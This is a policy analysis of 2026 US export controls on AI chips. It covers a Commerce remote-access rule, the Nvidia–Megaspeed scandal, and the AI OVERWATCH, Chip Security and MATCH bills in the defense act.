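BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. It reasoned that they don't pose the same threat as advanced AI models. That is true of the software, but ByteDance or Alibaba could run a recommender on the same chips it uses to train a language model, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers are running.

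Chinese companies can probably also still rent chips inside the United States, because the rule covers data centers abroad and these chips have not been exported. One argument for leaving this option open is that American operators earn the money and American officials can subpoena them.

BIS also tightened the checks it introduced on chip factories after the 2024 reports about TSMC and Huawei. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. Designers based in countries where AI chips need a license now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

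### A planned rule and a sudden scandal

BIS released the rule days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. But BIS had already asked the public in 2023 whether it should regulate cloud providers, and the House had passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. By late August 2026 a small group in the administration was working on a rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. In the week that Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule and that it could help the department answer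 its critics.

The scandal probably explains the rule's date better than its content. It may also explain BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the NSC had written the rule. Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension on 16 November and suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. He said, "I understand both sides of it," and left the same day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi.

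The Diffusion Rule is a useful comparison because it also dealt with Chinese access to chips through third countries. Four departments had spent a year on it, but it lost its political backing when Biden left office a week after publication. Fewer departments backed the November rule, but the president who would have to defend it was still in office. The November rule was also much narrower. It set license requirements for five new countries instead of all of them, and it spared the American cloud companies that might have lobbied hardest against it.

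The rule shows other signs of haste. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. Operators must work out for themselves how its 90-day deadline fits with the exemption for recommender systems, a point Morrison Foerster also raises. Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, has told the public that others wrote it. If Commerce does not believe in the rule, it can approve most applications case by case without changing the text.

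Commerce could also suspend the November rule, as it suspended the Affiliates Rule for the sake of the truce with China. The two rules are the same kind of regulation, and Chinese companies have at least as much reason to want the November rule gone.

### Three bills in the defense act

Congress has considered protecting chip controls by statute since 2025, when the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act. The bill, from Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the measure from that year's defense act. Banks's office maintains that the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the bill's core principles. If so, Banks got much of what he wanted, but through a regulation that BIS can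 rewrite.

By mid-July, Senate drafters had included three chip bills in the defense act for fiscal 2027, giving supporters of the controls another chance. The act then stalled because Senate Democrats, who objected to its cost and to the war in Iran, voted against opening debate (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to keep the chip bills in the final package. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, described this as the first time Scott had signaled support for the bills.

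As of 5 December 2026, the chip bills were not yet law. Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, and both houses still had to vote on it.

### A say for Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier version set the ban at two years. Commerce would also have to make certain certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before it licensed other advanced chips for those countries, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The version in the defense package also restricts remote access, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. (Rich McCormick, who wrote the bill on the Operating Committee, is a member of the House.)

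Banks introduced the bill in late April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). He presented it as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law, which made it harder for the White House to attack.

Even with the notice period, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to block a license that Trump wanted, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has had similar notice of large arms sales since the 1970s and has never stopped one with such a resolution. The notice would still tell members who was buying and when. In 2026 they learned about the 879,868 approved chips only because Brian Mast released confidential records six months after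 the first approvals.

### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them. Commerce would write the requirement in consultation with State, Defense and Energy, the same weak formula as in the 2018 Act.

One possible mechanism measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. The reply must be one that only that chip could have produced. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have caused the delay.

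Commerce could choose a weaker method, such as periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could prepare for scheduled inspections and that a year is too long to wait. Rehman claims no legal expertise and was reading the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The first objection is sound, though checking for missing chips is easier than searching for hidden ones, because the owner has to produce the chips. With enough warning, an owner could still borrow chips from someone else. The bill would also do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

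Nvidia has started to track chips on its own. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. Because Nvidia sells the chips, it has an interest in how much the software finds, which is an argument for having Commerce set the standard.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

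The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones. If they did not, the United States would itself restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China. BIS already has the means to do this, since it extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, but it exempted both countries.

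The original bill would have banned servicing outright. Negotiators softened it to require ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Servicing matters because lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits on silicon, need constant maintenance, and China already has many of them. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The MATCH Act reverses the approach of 2022 and 2023, when the administration restricted American companies first and then negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments. The earlier approach took longer and left gaps in the rules on servicing, but both governments had agreed to the result. Governments that act under a 150-day deadline might adopt only the minimum controls and drop them when the US government turns to other issues.

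### Who wants the bills

Supporters argue that voluntary restraint has failed. Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. The records of licensed sales strengthen the supporters' case, as does Huang's testimony to Scott's committee on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

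Opponents object to the bills' content and to including them in the defense act (NDAA). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) asked Congress to leave such provisions out of the act to avoid harming the American chip industry. In July, all three bills faced significant opposition in the technology industry. China's government called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). China could act on the complaint, because the suspensions that make up its truce with Washington expire on 10 January 2027, within weeks of when Trump would receive the defense act.

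Nvidia seems to have changed its position. Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and now appeared to support similar limits. The change may have cost Nvidia little, because it had stopped selling H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the country in its latest quarter.

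The White House had not taken a public position on the bills by mid-July. In November Bessent said that Nvidia's older chips needed no further restrictions, which suggests little enthusiasm for Congress's review of H200 licenses. But Trump may have to accept the bills to get the rest of the package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war, and so will have to sign almost anything in the defense act. Clinton signed the satellite provisions in 1998 for much the same reason. But Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

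Marketplace also quoted Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group campaigns for secure AI. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated 11 days after he resigned. Steinhauser spoke at about the time of Scott's endorsement, which probably improved the odds.

### What a later president could still undo

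Each bill would protect a different part of the controls:

| Later reversal | What it takes now | What the bills would change |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing Blackwell-class chips for China | BIS approval | AI OVERWATCH would forbid it for at least 18 months |
| Licensing many more H200s for China | BIS approval | AI OVERWATCH would add 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Ending the limits on remote access | A new regulation | AI OVERWATCH's own limits would probably remain |
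| Giving up on tracking exported chips | Nothing, since BIS does not require tracking | The Chip Security Act would require it, but let Commerce choose the method |
| Letting ASML service more machines in China | A Dutch decision | The MATCH Act would also require American permission |
| Suspending the Affiliates Rule for longer | A new regulation | Nothing |
| Licensing chips over other departments' objections | A decision by the Operating Committee's chair | Nothing |

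If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the 18-month ban could lapse in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office. The two-year version would have lasted until a few weeks before the inauguration. Either version would mainly bind Trump and do little to stop his successor from allowing sales of such chips.

One advantage of a short ban is that Congress could reconsider what to restrict in mid-2028, when Blackwell will be several years old. When Congress put satellites on the munitions list without an expiry date, it took more than a decade to let the president remove them.

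The last two rows of the table concern how the departments make decisions. McCormick's proposal for binding majority votes on the Operating Committee, which he also offered as an amendment to the defense bill, would address the last row. If Congress leaves the amendment out, Commerce could still license H200s over the objections of State, Defense and Energy, unless one of them appealed, and would only have to notify Congress 30 days in advance.
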